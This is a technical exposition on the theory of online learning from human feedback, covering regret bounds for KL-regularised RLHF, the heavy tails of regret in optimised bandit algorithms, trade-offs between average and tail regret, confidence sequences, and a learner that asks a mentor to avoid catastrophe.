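For a learner that collects data as it goes, squaring the errors makes the total loss grow much more slowly. If the reward error in round t is 1/√t, the errors over 10,000 rounds add up to about 199, and their squares add up to about 9.8. Over a million rounds, the totals are about 2,000 and 14. The sum of the errors grows as √T, where T is the number of rounds, while the sum of their squares grows as ln T.

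Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, turned this observation into a theorem. Their algorithm, KL-UCB, adds a bonus to each response's estimated reward according to how uncertain the estimate is, and then uses the regularised optimum for those raised rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regularised regret is at most a constant times

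(1/β) · d_E · ln(NT/δ),

where d_E, called the eluder dimension, measures how often new data can surprise the learner. For a reward with d features, it is roughly d, up to a logarithm.

The theorem needs no assumption about how well the reference policy covers good responses. Because the raised rewards are at least as high as the true ones, the proof can bound each round's loss by the squared errors on responses from the learner's current policy, which are the responses that receive feedback. The feedback in the theorem is a numerical score. The researchers say their results extend readily to comparisons, but they don't prove it.

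They also note that large language models have improved substantially with only tens of thousands of samples, which they see as evidence that KL-regularised learning is efficient. This only weakly supports the theorem, since pretraining could also explain the efficiency.

*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows when the logarithmic rate applies to a simple choice among k options. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, the regularised regret of a version of KL-UCB over T rounds is of order k(ln T)²/β if β is at least √(k/T), and of order √(kT) if β is smaller, ignoring some logarithms. Nearly matching lower bounds show that little improvement is possible in either case. With 10 options and 100,000 rounds, the rate changes at β = 0.01.

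### Is greedy sampling enough?

KL-UCB explores by raising uncertain reward estimates, which is hard to do for a neural network. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* shows that an online algorithm can skip this step. In each round, the algorithm draws one response from the regularised optimal policy for the current reward model and one from the reference policy. A person compares them, and the algorithm refits the reward model by maximum likelihood.

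This works because the penalty already forces some exploration. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the regularised optimum raises or lowers each response's reference probability by a factor of at most exp(1/β). With β = 1, every response keeps at least 1/e (about 37%) of its reference probability, so a response that the reward model underrates still appears often enough for people to correct its score.

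With probability at least 1 − δ, the regularised regret again grows only logarithmically with T, but the bound includes a factor of exp(1/β). For a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons that guarantees a regularised loss of at most ε is

6 · exp(2/β + 1) · C₀ · ln(N/δ) / (βε),

also with probability at least 1 − δ. C₀ measures how well the dataset covers pairs of responses from the reference policy. For ε = 0.01 and β = 1, the formula gives about 12,000 times C₀ ln(N/δ). For β = 0.1, it gives about 8 trillion times that quantity. The paper also proves logarithmic regret and a 1/ε rate for preferences that no reward function can explain.

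The experiments used simulated preferences over six responses, with β = 1, so they don't test the small values of β at which the bounds become useless. Greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than optimistic methods, but its regret grew at a similar rate.

The exponential factor may be partly an artefact of the proof. Since one response in every comparison comes from the reference policy, the online learner keeps comparing the response it rates highest with alternatives, even when β is tiny. If A and B are the only responses and the reference policy produces them equally often, at least half of all comparisons are between A and B. But if the reference policy rarely produces the best response, the learner may need many comparisons before that response appears.

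### What the regularised loss leaves out

All of these fast rates are for loss measured against the regularised optimum, which may earn much less reward than the best policy. With β = 1 in the running example, the regularised optimum produces B 30% of the time. A learner that followed it exactly would have no regularised regret but would lose about 2,500 in true reward over 10,000 rounds.

A smaller β doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose β = 0.1, the reference policy produces A only once in a million responses, and every other response has B's reward. The optimal regularised policy then raises A's probability by a factor of about 4,800, but still produces A only 0.5% of the time. It therefore misses 0.84 of the 0.85 in expected reward that it could gain by always producing A.

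A very strong penalty makes the regularised goal trivial. For a single choice with rewards between 0 and 1, the reference policy's regularised loss is at most 1/(8β). With β = 12.5, the reference policy therefore has a loss of at most 0.01 without any labels.

The regularised objective suits a designer who values staying close to the reference policy in itself, perhaps to preserve fluent and varied responses. A designer who wants the highest true reward would have to choose a much smaller β. For a single choice among 1,000 responses that the reference policy produces equally often, the regularised optimum is guaranteed to be within β ln 1,000 of the best reward. Guaranteeing a difference below 0.01 requires β to be about 0.0014. As Liu points out, a penalty this weak brings back the 1/ε² requirement, so the designer again needs about 10,000 units of data.

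## What happens to a fast learner when early feedback is misleading?

If a learner chooses its own comparisons, a few misleading labels in a row can lead to a lasting mistake, because the learner may stop collecting the labels that would correct it. These failures can be rare enough that the average regret stays small, even though regret is very high in the runs where they happen.

### Ways of answering as arms of a bandit

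Theorists study this problem with a model called the multi-armed bandit. In each round, a learner picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward that depends only on that arm. Human feedback fits this model if each arm is a style of answering, such as detailed or brief. The learner answers a new prompt in one style, and a judge compares the answer with a fixed reference answer to the same prompt. The reward is 1 if the judge prefers the learner's answer and 0 otherwise.

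Suppose the detailed style wins 70% of these comparisons and the brief style wins 60%. Each use of the brief style yields 0.1 fewer wins on average, so the regret after T rounds is 0.1 times the number of rounds in which the learner used it. A learner that always used the brief style would have a regret of 1,000 after 10,000 rounds.

### The least a learner can explore

In 1985, Lai and Robbins proved a lower bound on how often a learner has to try an inferior arm. If the better arm wins with probability p₁ and the other with probability p₂, the average number of trials of the worse arm over T rounds is, for large T, at least about

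ln T / d(p₂, p₁), where d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The function d is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no outcomes with probabilities p and q. For win rates of 0.6 and 0.7 it is 0.0226, so the learner has to use the brief style about 408 times in 10,000 rounds, which gives a regret of about 41. Over a million rounds, the figures rise only to 612 and 61.

The bound arises because the learner must do well on more than one problem. If the brief style won 60% of n trials, it could still be the better style, with a true win rate just above 70%. The probability of results this misleading is about exp(−n · d(0.6, 0.7)). Giving up on the style in that case would lead to a loss proportional to T, so the learner can safely stop trying it only when this probability falls to about 1/T. Solving for n gives the formula. The bound applies to every consistent learner, meaning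 one whose average number of wrong picks grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem of the relevant kind.

An algorithm is called optimised if it matches the bound on all those problems. One example is KL-UCB, which calculates the highest win rate q that is still plausible for each arm. After N trials of an arm with an observed win rate p̂, this is the largest q for which N · d(p̂, q) is at most ln t, where t is the current round. It then picks the arm with the highest q. Thompson sampling, another example, randomly draws a plausible win rate for each arm and picks the arm with the highest draw.

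### How heavy the tail of regret is

Optimised algorithms have the smallest possible average regret for large T, but the Lai-Robbins bound doesn't show how that regret varies from run to run. Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, proved that for many kinds of continuous reward,

P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x.

The tail exponent κ is therefore 1, so a regret ten times larger is only about ten times rarer. Here ≈ means that ln P divided by ln x approaches −1, which ignores constant factors. The result holds for x from any fixed power of T, however small, up to nearly the largest possible regret.

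The theorem covers, for example, normally distributed rewards with a known variance and rewards with a lowest possible value, as long as that value has zero probability. Within these classes, the heavy tail appears on every problem, including easy ones with a wide gap between the arms.

Minimising average regret makes the tail of the regret distribution about as heavy as a logarithmic average allows. If runs with regret proportional to T had a probability well above (ln T)/T, they alone would push the average above ln T.

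Very large regret is far more likely than you would expect from typical runs. Fan and Glynn cite their earlier result that, for normal rewards with variance 1, the regret in most runs is close to a bell curve. With two arms whose means are 0.1 apart and 10,000 rounds, the curve has a mean of about 184 and a standard deviation of about 86. A regret above 800, which takes more than 8,000 wrong picks, would be seven standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal distribution, the probability of that is less than one in a trillion, but by the 1/x rule it is roughly one in 8,000. Fan and Glynn simulated the same two arms over 7,000 rounds and found a tail exponent close to 1.

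The mean squared regret shows the problem better than the mean regret. Under this theorem, the mean squared regret grows at least nearly as fast as T, so the standard deviation of regret across all runs grows at least roughly as fast as √T, while the mean regret grows as ln T.

### Why the tail has to be heavy

The proof uses a technique called change of measure, which compares the real problem with an imaginary one. Let the arms have mean rewards μ₁ and μ₂, with μ₁ larger, and let d now be the KL divergence for the kind of reward in question. For two arms, the argument has four steps:

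1. Imagine a second problem that differs only in the mean of arm 1, which is some value m below μ₂. Arm 2 is now the best, so an optimised learner tries arm 1 only about ln T / d(m, μ₂) times and uses arm 2 in nearly all the other rounds.
2. Rewards that look as if arm 1 had mean m can also occur in the real problem, though they are less likely. A typical sequence of n such rewards is about exp(−n · d(m, μ₁)) times as likely in the real problem as in the imaginary one.
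3. The learner's choices depend only on the rewards it receives, so it reacts to the same rewards in the same way. Putting the number of trials from step 1 into step 2 gives

   P(arm 2 gets nearly all rounds) ≳ exp(−ln T · d(m, μ₁)/d(m, μ₂)) = T^(−d(m, μ₁)/d(m, μ₂)).

4. This holds for every m below μ₂, so the best bound comes from the m that makes the ratio of divergences smallest.

For normal rewards with equal variances, the ratio is ((μ₁ − m)/(μ₂ − m))². It is 4 when m is one gap (μ₁ − μ₂) below μ₂, 1.21 when m is ten gaps below, and 1.02 when m is a hundred gaps below. The ratio approaches 1 as m falls, so the probability of a disaster is at least about 1/T.

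The result follows from how little an optimised learner explores. It stops trying an arm after the smallest number of bad trials that keeps its average regret low, so a disaster takes only that many misleading rewards. This number grows as ln T, and the probability of a misleading sequence falls exponentially with its length, so the probability of a disaster falls as a power of T.

### An unlucky start for the better option

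Suppose a learner uses KL-UCB, and the detailed style loses its first n comparisons although it would win 70% in the long run. At round t, the highest win rate that is still plausible for the detailed style is 1 − t^(−1/n). The learner won't try that style again until this value exceeds 0.6, the win rate of the brief style, at about round 2.5ⁿ.

| Losses in a row at the start | Probability | Next trial of the better style |
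|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 410 | after round 98 |
| 10 | 1 in 170,000 | after round 9,500 |
| 15 | 1 in 70 million | after round 930,000 |

The real waits are longer, especially early on, because the plausible limit for the brief style is above 0.6. Ten losses in a row therefore reduce the total number of wins by at least 950, compared with an average regret of about 41 over 10,000 rounds.

Each further loss multiplies the wait by at least 2.5 and its probability by 0.3. The product is 0.75, so longer waits add less and less to the average regret and are hard to see in it. For the mean squared regret, the product is 2.5² × 0.3, or about 1.9, so the longest waits contribute the most.

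A lucky start for the worse style does much less harm. The brief style wins its first ten comparisons with probability 0.6¹⁰, or one in 165, about a thousand times the probability that the detailed style loses its first ten. But the learner then keeps using the brief style and receiving labels on it. After about 30 more rounds at the style's usual win rate, its observed average is back down to 0.7, and the learner loses about four wins in total.

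Overrating alone can keep a learner on a bad arm for T rounds only if the arm gives a number of unusually good rewards proportional to T, and the probability of that falls exponentially with T. Fan and Glynn prove that in runs with large regret, the learner's estimates of the inferior arms are almost certainly accurate. The large regret therefore comes from underrating the best arm.

Optimism gives an online learner only limited protection against misleading early feedback. An optimistic learner eventually returns to an underrated response, but its allowance for uncertainty grows only as ln t, so the wait grows exponentially with the length of the bad start.

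### The exponent for yes-or-no judgements

With yes-or-no feedback, the tail is lighter than 1/x because no single result can be worse than a loss. The ratio of divergences in the proof is smallest when m is zero, which corresponds to losing every trial. The tail exponent is then

κ = ln(1 − p₁) / ln(1 − p₂).

For win rates of 0.7 and 0.6, the exponent is 1.31, which matches the waits in the table. Fan and Glynn prove that the tail of any optimised algorithm is at least this heavy, and that KL-UCB's tail has exactly this exponent.

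| Win rates | Tail exponent κ | How much rarer a tenfold larger regret is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.60 | 2.51 | 330 times |
| 0.70 and 0.60 | 1.31 | 21 times |
| 0.55 and 0.50 | 1.15 | 14 times |
| 0.51 and 0.50 | 1.03 | 11 times |

As the two win rates approach each other, the exponent approaches 1. The same is true for every class of rewards the theory covers, so any optimised algorithm has a tail close to 1/x on some problems. A wrong pick loses less per round when the options are close, which partly offsets the heavier tail. With win rates of 0.51 and 0.50, 10,000 wrong picks reduce the number of wins by only 100 on average.

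With more than two arms, the tail depends only on the best two, because the third-best arm can take over only if both better arms start unluckily. If a third style won 50% of the time, the exponent for it to take over would be 1.74 + 1.32, or about 3.1. Every inferior arm does, however, add to the average regret.

Fan and Glynn checked the formula in simulations where the worse arm won 40% of the time and the better arm won 47.5%, 50% or 52.5%. These simulations ran for 10,000, 5,000 and 3,400 rounds respectively, and the measured exponents came close to the predicted 1.26, 1.36 and 1.46. The theory is about very long runs, but it also works well over a few thousand rounds.

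Developers also ask people for ratings, for example from one to five. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, found the exact exponent for rewards that take a known, finite set of values. Let ν₁ be the true distribution of ratings for the best arm and μ₂ the mean rating of the second best. The exponent is the smallest value of

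KL(ν, ν₁) / KL_inf(ν, μ₂)

over all distributions ν on the same ratings with a mean below μ₂. The numerator measures how unlikely it is, per trial, that ratings from the best arm would look like ν. The denominator is the smallest divergence between ν and any distribution with a mean of at least μ₂, so it measures how quickly such ratings would convince the learner that the arm is inferior. With only two possible ratings, the formula reduces to the ratio of logarithms above. With more, two arms with the same average ratings as before can have a different tail, because the exponent depends on how the best arm's ratings are spread.

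Panda and Agrawal prove this for an extension of KL-UCB that doesn't assume the rewards follow a particular formula. For rewards that can take any value in a known range, they show that the algorithm's tail is no heavier than about 1/x, but the exact exponent is still unknown. They leave the fragility of Thompson sampling to later work.

These failures are very rare for a single learner with independent yes-or-no feedback. Ten losses in a row for a style that wins 70% of the time would hardly ever matter to a developer who trains one system. The risk is more serious for a developer who runs many learners, perhaps one for each user, because about 24 out of 10,000 would start with five losses in a row. It is also more serious when the feedback doesn't behave as the algorithm assumes.

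### Noisier rewards than the algorithm assumes

Fan and Glynn studied KL-UCB when it is designed for normal rewards with variance σ² but the actual variance is σ₀². The tail exponent of the regret is then σ²/σ₀². If the actual variance is larger than assumed, this exponent is below 1, and the average regret grows at least about as fast as T^(1 − σ²/σ₀²) instead of ln T. That rate is √T when the actual variance is twice the assumed variance and T^0.75 when it is four times as large.

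The paper describes optimised algorithms as fragile to even the slightest error of this kind, which is true for long enough runs. But if the true variance is 10% higher than the algorithm assumes, the growth rate is T^0.09, which, ignoring constants, doesn't overtake ln T until after more than 10¹⁷ rounds. A small error therefore makes little practical difference to the average, but an error by a factor of two or more can matter within a few thousand rounds.

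Simulations with mean rewards of 0.1 and 0 raised the actual variance from 1 to 4 while keeping the algorithm's assumed variance at 1. The probability that the worse arm got at least 80% of the rounds fell roughly as T^(−1/σ₀²), as predicted, where T is the number of rounds and σ₀² is the actual variance. For a variance of 4 and 10,000 rounds, this expression equals 0.1.

A yes-or-no reward can't have an unexpected variance, because its win rate determines its variance. But successive rewards can be correlated, including yes-or-no rewards.

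### Losses that come in clusters

Fan and Glynn calculated the tail exponent for a best arm that wins 80% of the time overall but is more likely to lose right after a loss. KL-UCB treats these results as independent.

| Chance of a loss after a loss | κ if the other arm wins 70% | κ if the other arm wins 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 1.34 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 40% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
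| 50% | 0.58 | 0.50 |

All these values follow from the earlier formula, with 1 − p₁ replaced by the chance of a loss after a loss, which determines how likely a long losing streak is. In the bottom row, average regret grows at least about as fast as T^0.42 or √T, even though the algorithm assumes the right kind of reward and the arm's long-run win rate hasn't changed.

Continuous rewards behave similarly. If each reward depends on the same arm's previous reward with coefficient b, and the algorithm assumes the correct overall variance, the tail is at least as heavy as one with exponent (1 − b)/(1 + b), which is one third for b = 0.5. Simulations with b from 0 to 0.9 closely matched this exponent.

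Human feedback could easily contain such clusters. A learner might draw several difficult prompts in a row, or send a batch of answers to one judge who dislikes long replies. However, the calculation may exaggerate the effect, because it assumes that an arm's sequence of rewards advances only when the learner tries that arm. Under that assumption, a judge's bad mood would last until the learner returned to the detailed style, even many rounds later. In practice the judge would probably have changed by then, but the first few trials usually come close together, so they could still share bad luck.

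### From separate rewards to direct comparisons

When a judge always compares the learner's answer with a fixed reference, the problem is an ordinary bandit with yes-or-no feedback, and the theorems apply directly if the judgements are independent and the win rates stay constant. RLHF usually compares two of the system's own responses, a setting theorists call a dueling bandit. There appears to be no published theorem on the tail of regret in dueling bandits or RLHF. The case for heavy tails there relies on a reduction that relates the setting to the ordinary bandit.

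The analogy is close for two responses. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and colleagues, 2015) proves a counterpart of the Lai-Robbins bound. If people choose A over B 70% of the time, as in the running example, a learner has to compare the two at least about ln T / d(0.3, 0.5) times on average in T rounds, or 112 times in 10,000 rounds. After that, the best choice is to use A for both responses, which gives no new information. The paper also presents an algorithm whose average regret matches the bound.

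The change-of-measure argument also applies here, with 0.5 in place of the second arm's win rate. If A loses its first n comparisons with B, the algorithm drops A until about round 2ⁿ, ignoring a constant. Until then it compares B with itself, so nothing can correct the mistake. The probability of n losses is 0.3ⁿ, which suggests a tail exponent of ln 0.3 / ln 0.5, or about 1.74. For a closer pair, in which people choose A 55% of the time, the exponent would be about 1.15. These exponents are extrapolated from the bandit proof, and the case of many responses would need a separate proof.

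General methods for converting dueling bandit problems into ordinary ones are of limited help here. *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) shows how to build dueling algorithms out of ordinary bandit algorithms. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) extends one such method to any set of options where one beats each of the others more than half the time. These methods transfer upper bounds on regret, including some that hold with high probability. A heavy tail is a lower bound, so it doesn't transfer in the same way. In constructions where two bandit algorithms play against each other, each one's win rate also changes as its opponent learns, which breaks an assumption of Fan and Glynn's theorem.

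A careless conversion can even create a new failure. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) describes a learner that treats each pair of policies as a single arm and tries to make the first policy beat the second by as much as possible, so it learns to pair the best policy with the worst. In the running example, it would compare A with B forever, so half of all responses would be B and the regret would grow in proportion to T.

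### How a KL penalty changes the picture

A bandit algorithm can stop trying an arm for an exponentially long time, but a KL penalty forces the learner to keep exploring, so an underrated response still receives some labels. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) analyses a learner that draws both responses from its current policy and then refits the reward model.

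Kang measures the reward lost by choosing the reward model's top-ranked response in each round. The expected total stays below a fixed limit however long the learner runs, provided that the true reward is among the functions the learner considers and that each of those functions gives one response a clearly higher reward than the rest. The total can stay below a fixed limit, rather than growing as ln T as in the Lai-Robbins bound, because it excludes the reward lost to inferior responses that the policy produces while learning. It stays finite only if the probability that the reward model still ranks the wrong response first falls quickly over the rounds.

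The labels that would correct a mistake can still arrive slowly. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, three misleading labels led to a policy that produced B rather than A at odds of 120,000 to 1. If both responses in each round came from that policy, people would compare A with B only about once in 60,000 rounds.

High-probability guarantees for online RLHF don't generally rule out heavy-tailed regret. The online theorem in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, but the designer must choose δ in advance and use it to set how much the learner explores. The theorem doesn't limit regret in the runs where its bound fails.

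The greedy algorithm in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* has no setting that depends on the failure probability δ, so its guarantee holds for every δ at once. Since the bound grows only as ln(1/δ), regularised regrets far above its typical level must be exponentially rare. But when the penalty weight β is 0.1, the bound's factor of exp(1/β) exceeds 10,000. With rewards between 0 and 1, a learner could lose at most 10,000 in 10,000 rounds anyway, so the guarantee would put no useful limit on the loss in a run of that length. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) proves new high-probability bounds for the same algorithm and finds that the exponential factor still dominates when the penalty is weak. In that case, an algorithm that explores deliberately has the better guarantee.

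## What does it cost to make bad runs rarer?

A learner can make bad runs rarer by exploring for longer, which usually raises its average regret. The increase is often low, because each extra trial adds a small fixed amount of regret while cutting the chance of a lasting mistake by a constant factor.

### Testing for longer before committing

Suppose a learner tries two styles of answering m times each, then uses the style with more wins for the next 100,000 rounds. As before, the detailed style wins 70% of its comparisons and the brief style wins 60%. The chance of choosing the brief style is at most exp(−0.01m), by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far averages stray from their true values.

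Each trial of the brief style loses 0.1 wins on average, and a wrong commitment loses 10,000. The average regret is therefore at most 0.1m + 10,000 exp(−0.01m).

| Trials of each style | Chance of a wrong commitment, at most | Average regret, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5% | 528 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 117 |
| 691 | 0.1% | 79 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 100 |
| 1,382 | 0.0001% | 138 |

The bound on average regret is lowest at 691 trials of each style. Doubling the trials raises the bound by 75% but makes committing to the wrong style a thousand times rarer. After that, every 230 trials of each style add 23 to the bound and make the mistake another ten times rarer.

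A designer who looks only at the average would stop at 691. The bound is lowest when the failure probability is 1/(NΔ²), where Δ is the gap between the win rates and N is the number of rounds after the commitment. Wrong commitments then add only 1/Δ (10 in this example) to the average, regardless of N, but a wrong commitment still adds 10,000 in a run where it happens.

Hoeffding's inequality overstates both the risk of committing wrongly and the benefit of more trials. Under a normal approximation, the true average regret reaches its minimum of 53 at about 445 trials. With that many trials, the learner commits wrongly in one run out of 1,200. Doubling the trials raises average regret to 89 and makes wrong commitments about 190 times rarer.

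Longer tests also protect a designer who has overestimated the gap. If the true gap is 0.05, the bound on average regret is about 920 with 691 trials and 230 with 1,382, so the longer test is better on average too. But no single test length suits every gap. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022) point out in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk* that the worst-case average regret of learners that explore and then commit grows as T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds. Better learners keep it close to √T.

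### Exploring more by a constant factor

A learner that keeps adjusting its choices can get the same kind of protection. In round t, KL-UCB uses a limit of ln t to decide which win rates are still plausible. Fan and Glynn raise this limit to about (1 + b) ln t for some positive b, so the learner needs more evidence before it neglects an arm.

This multiplies the tail exponent by 1 + b and, for large T, the average regret by about the same factor. With win rates of 0.7 and 0.6 and b = 1, the exponent rises from 1.31 to 2.63, so a regret ten times larger is about 420 times rarer instead of 21 times rarer. By the Lai-Robbins formula, the average regret over 10,000 rounds rises from about 41 to 82.

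The change works by shortening the wait after an unlucky start. If the detailed style loses its first ten comparisons, the learner now returns to it after about round 98 instead of round 9,500. A wait until round 9,500 now requires twenty losses in a row instead of ten, which happens about once in 29 billion runs instead of once in 170,000.

Fan and Glynn prove that the exponent is at least 1 + b for any independent rewards between 0 and 1, so the protection extends to ratings on a fixed scale. With b = 1, the mean squared regret no longer grows as a power of T. The extra exploration also allows for some errors in the algorithm's assumptions. In the earlier example of clustered losses, doubling the exploration raises the lowest exponent from 0.50 to 1.00, roughly the level at which average regret stops growing as a power of T.

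### Why near-logarithmic regret excludes light tails

However large b is, the probability of a disaster falls only as a power of T. Simchi-Levi and colleagues call a learner light-tailed if its probability of regret proportional to T falls at least as fast as exp(−T^c) for some positive c, ignoring constant factors. They prove that a learner cannot be light-tailed if its average regret on every fixed problem grows more slowly than every positive power of T. So no learner with logarithmic regret is light-tailed, and this includes standard versions of Thompson sampling.

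The proof adapts the change-of-measure argument from the previous section, using a second problem in which the original best arm is the worst. The lower a learner's average regret R₂ on the second problem, the fewer bad results it takes to make the learner stop choosing that arm in the original problem.

In a follow-up, Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, turn this into an explicit limit for two arms with normal noise. For large T,

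P(regret > x) ≥ exp(−C · R₂),

where C depends on the arms and the noise, and x can be almost as large as the regret of always using the worse arm. If R₂ is a multiple of ln T, the right-hand side is a power of 1/T. To bring the probability down to about exp(−√T), the learner has to accept an average regret of order √T on the second problem.

### The frontier between average regret and tail risk

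The same paper works out the lightest possible tail for each level of average regret. Suppose the average regret grows as T^ρ on any fixed problem and as T^α on the worst problem for each T, with α at least ½ and ρ between 0 and α. The table gives the fastest possible growth of −ln P(regret > x) for x well above the average regret, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| | Learner knows T | Learner doesn't know T |
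|---|---|---|
| Fixed problem | T^ρ | x^ρ |
| Worst problem | smaller of x/T^(1−α) and T^ρ | smaller of x/T^(1−α) and x^ρ |

At one end of the frontier, where ρ = 0, the average regret on a fixed problem is logarithmic, but the probability of regret proportional to T falls only as a power of T. At the other end, where α = ρ = ½, that probability falls as exp(−√T), but the average regret can be of order √T even on easy problems. Raising α above ½ allows an even lighter tail, but the worst-case average regret then grows faster than √T.

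Intermediate choices are possible. With ρ = ¼ and 10,000 rounds, T^ρ is 10, and exp(−10) is about one in 22,000. With ρ = ½, T^ρ is 100, and exp(−100) is too small to matter. (The real probabilities depend on the omitted constants.)

Knowing the number of rounds in advance helps most with moderately large regrets on a fixed problem. For a regret above 10,000 in a million rounds with ρ = ½, the exponent is of order 1,000 if the learner is given the number of rounds in advance and 100 if it isn't.

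### A learner that reaches the frontier

Simchi-Levi and colleagues reach these limits with successive elimination. The learner tries every remaining arm once per phase, and permanently drops an arm when its observed average plus a margin falls below another arm's average minus the same margin. With K arms and n trials of each, the margin is the smaller of

η₁ (T/K)^α √(ln T) / n and η₂ √(T^ρ ln T / n),

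where η₁ and η₂ are positive settings.

The second expression is the standard margin widened by a factor of T^(ρ/2). Noise exceeds this margin with probability about exp(−T^ρ), however many trials there have been, so the learner almost never drops the best arm.

This wide margin alone would make the learner explore too long when two arms are nearly tied. The first expression shrinks faster with n and sets the margin after roughly T^(2α−ρ) trials. The learner then drops an arm that trails by Δ after about T^α/Δ trials, which adds about T^α to the regret whatever the gap. The narrower margin is still safe because a mistake requires noise that exceeds both the margin and the true gap, which is unlikely at small n because of the margin and at large n because of the gap.

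When ρ is positive, changing η₁ and η₂ affects the constants in these results but not the growth rates. Underestimating the noise therefore doesn't bring back the heavy tail, although it does with standard algorithms.

If the learner doesn't know T, successive elimination fails because margins suited to a short run can permanently eliminate the best arm. An upper-confidence learner instead keeps every arm available and widens the margins as the rounds go by.

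### What the light tail costs in practice

The constants can add a lot of regret. The 2022 version for two arms uses a margin of σ√(ηT ln T)/n, where σ measures the noise, and its guarantee on average regret requires η to be at least 4. For yes-or-no rewards, σ is at most ½. With those values, 100,000 rounds and win rates 0.1 apart, the learner would typically need about 21,000 trials of each arm before dropping the worse one, which gives a regret of about 2,100. The learner that commits after 1,382 trials of each arm has an average regret of at most 138 and a failure probability of at most one in a million, but its designer had to know the gap roughly in advance.

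Smaller margins did well in simulations. Simchi-Levi and colleagues ran each algorithm 5,000 times on two arms with mean rewards of 0.2 and 0.8, over 500 rounds. Always using the better arm would give an average total reward of 400, and always using the worse arm would give 100. At the best settings tested, standard UCB averaged 390 and the light-tailed version averaged 393. At settings with little exploration, standard UCB often finished near 100, while the light-tailed version almost never did.

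With four arms, the light-tailed version's average fell from 371 at the smallest margin to 310 at the largest, while standard UCB's rose from 339 to 369. The light tail therefore did little harm with good settings, but choosing too wide a margin made every run worse.

The light-tailed design also removes the need to choose the failure probability δ in advance. With a single choice of settings, the regret is, for every δ at once and with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

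σ √(KT) · ln(T/δ) / √(ln T).

Over 100,000 rounds, lowering δ from one in twenty to one in a million multiplies this bound by about 1.7. For a fixed dataset with 1,000 features, the same change raises the error bound by only about 0.5%.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues extend the method to rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features. Their bound on average regret in this setting is about √d · ln T times the usual one. The setting is closer to a reward model, but the feedback is still a numerical score instead of a comparison.

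### Checking the data repeatedly

Developers often look at their data several times and stop as soon as one option seems clearly better. An ordinary confidence interval isn't designed for this. Suppose people are equally likely to choose A or B, and a developer tests for a difference at the 5% level after every 100 labels. Each test alone has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but a normal approximation gives these chances of at least one:

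| Number of checks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

If the checks went on forever, a false alarm would be certain. A false alarm does no harm when the two options are exactly equal. But the figures are almost the same when A is very slightly better, and nearly half of the false alarms would then favour B.

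A confidence sequence solves this problem. It provides an interval after every label, with at most a 5% chance that any of these intervals ever excludes the true value. To build one for the share of people who choose A, start by testing whether the share could be 50%. If k of the first n people chose A, calculate

M = 2ⁿ / ((n + 1) · C(n, k)),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. M measures how much better the labels fit a share drawn at random between 0 and 1 than a share of exactly 50%.

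If the true share is 50%, M's expected next value always equals its current value, like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays a fair game. Such a gambler has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20 (Ville's inequality). The developer can therefore check M after every label and reject 50% as soon as M reaches 20. The developer then applies the same test to every other possible share, and the interval consists of the shares that haven't been rejected.

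Making bad runs rarer requires stronger evidence. With 100 labels, the developer needs at least 66 votes for one side to reject 50%, compared with 61 in a single test. In the running example, where 70% of people choose A, the developer can typically reject 50% after about 60 labels, compared with about 24 for a single test at a time fixed in advance. Raising the threshold from 20 to a million cuts the lifetime chance of a false alarm to one in a million and raises the typical number of labels to about 200.

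The guarantee still holds if earlier labels influence when the learner stops or what people compare next, as long as each new label follows the true preference probability. Similarly, the ln T in bandit algorithms' margins helps keep every interval valid over the whole run. But if a learner stops collecting labels on a response, that response's interval stays wide, even though it is valid.

### Asking a person before acting

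The methods described so far reduce the number of serious mistakes, but they still learn by trial and error. When a single mistake could cause irreparable harm, a learner needs to find out which actions are safe without trying them.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that, in each round, sees a situation and either acts on its own or asks a mentor, whose action is then carried out. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the goal is to maximise the product of the payoffs. A learner that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds, even though its average payoff is 0.999.

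Regret here is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. The learner never observes the payoffs, so all its information comes from the mentor. Plaut and colleagues make two main assumptions:

- **Similar situations call for similar actions.** If the learner copies what the mentor did in another situation, the added risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.
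- **The mentor's behaviour is learnable.** It belongs to a known class of policies that a standard online algorithm could learn. For some classes, this also requires that the situations aren't too concentrated in a few places.

Without the second assumption, if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret approaches 1, so the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe that a perfect mentor would have avoided. For example, if L = 1 and the possible situations are divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own safe action, a wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000. But a learner that asks about 1,000 sections has to guess in the other 9,000, and after a million rounds its chance of having avoided catastrophe is roughly 1 in 80,000.

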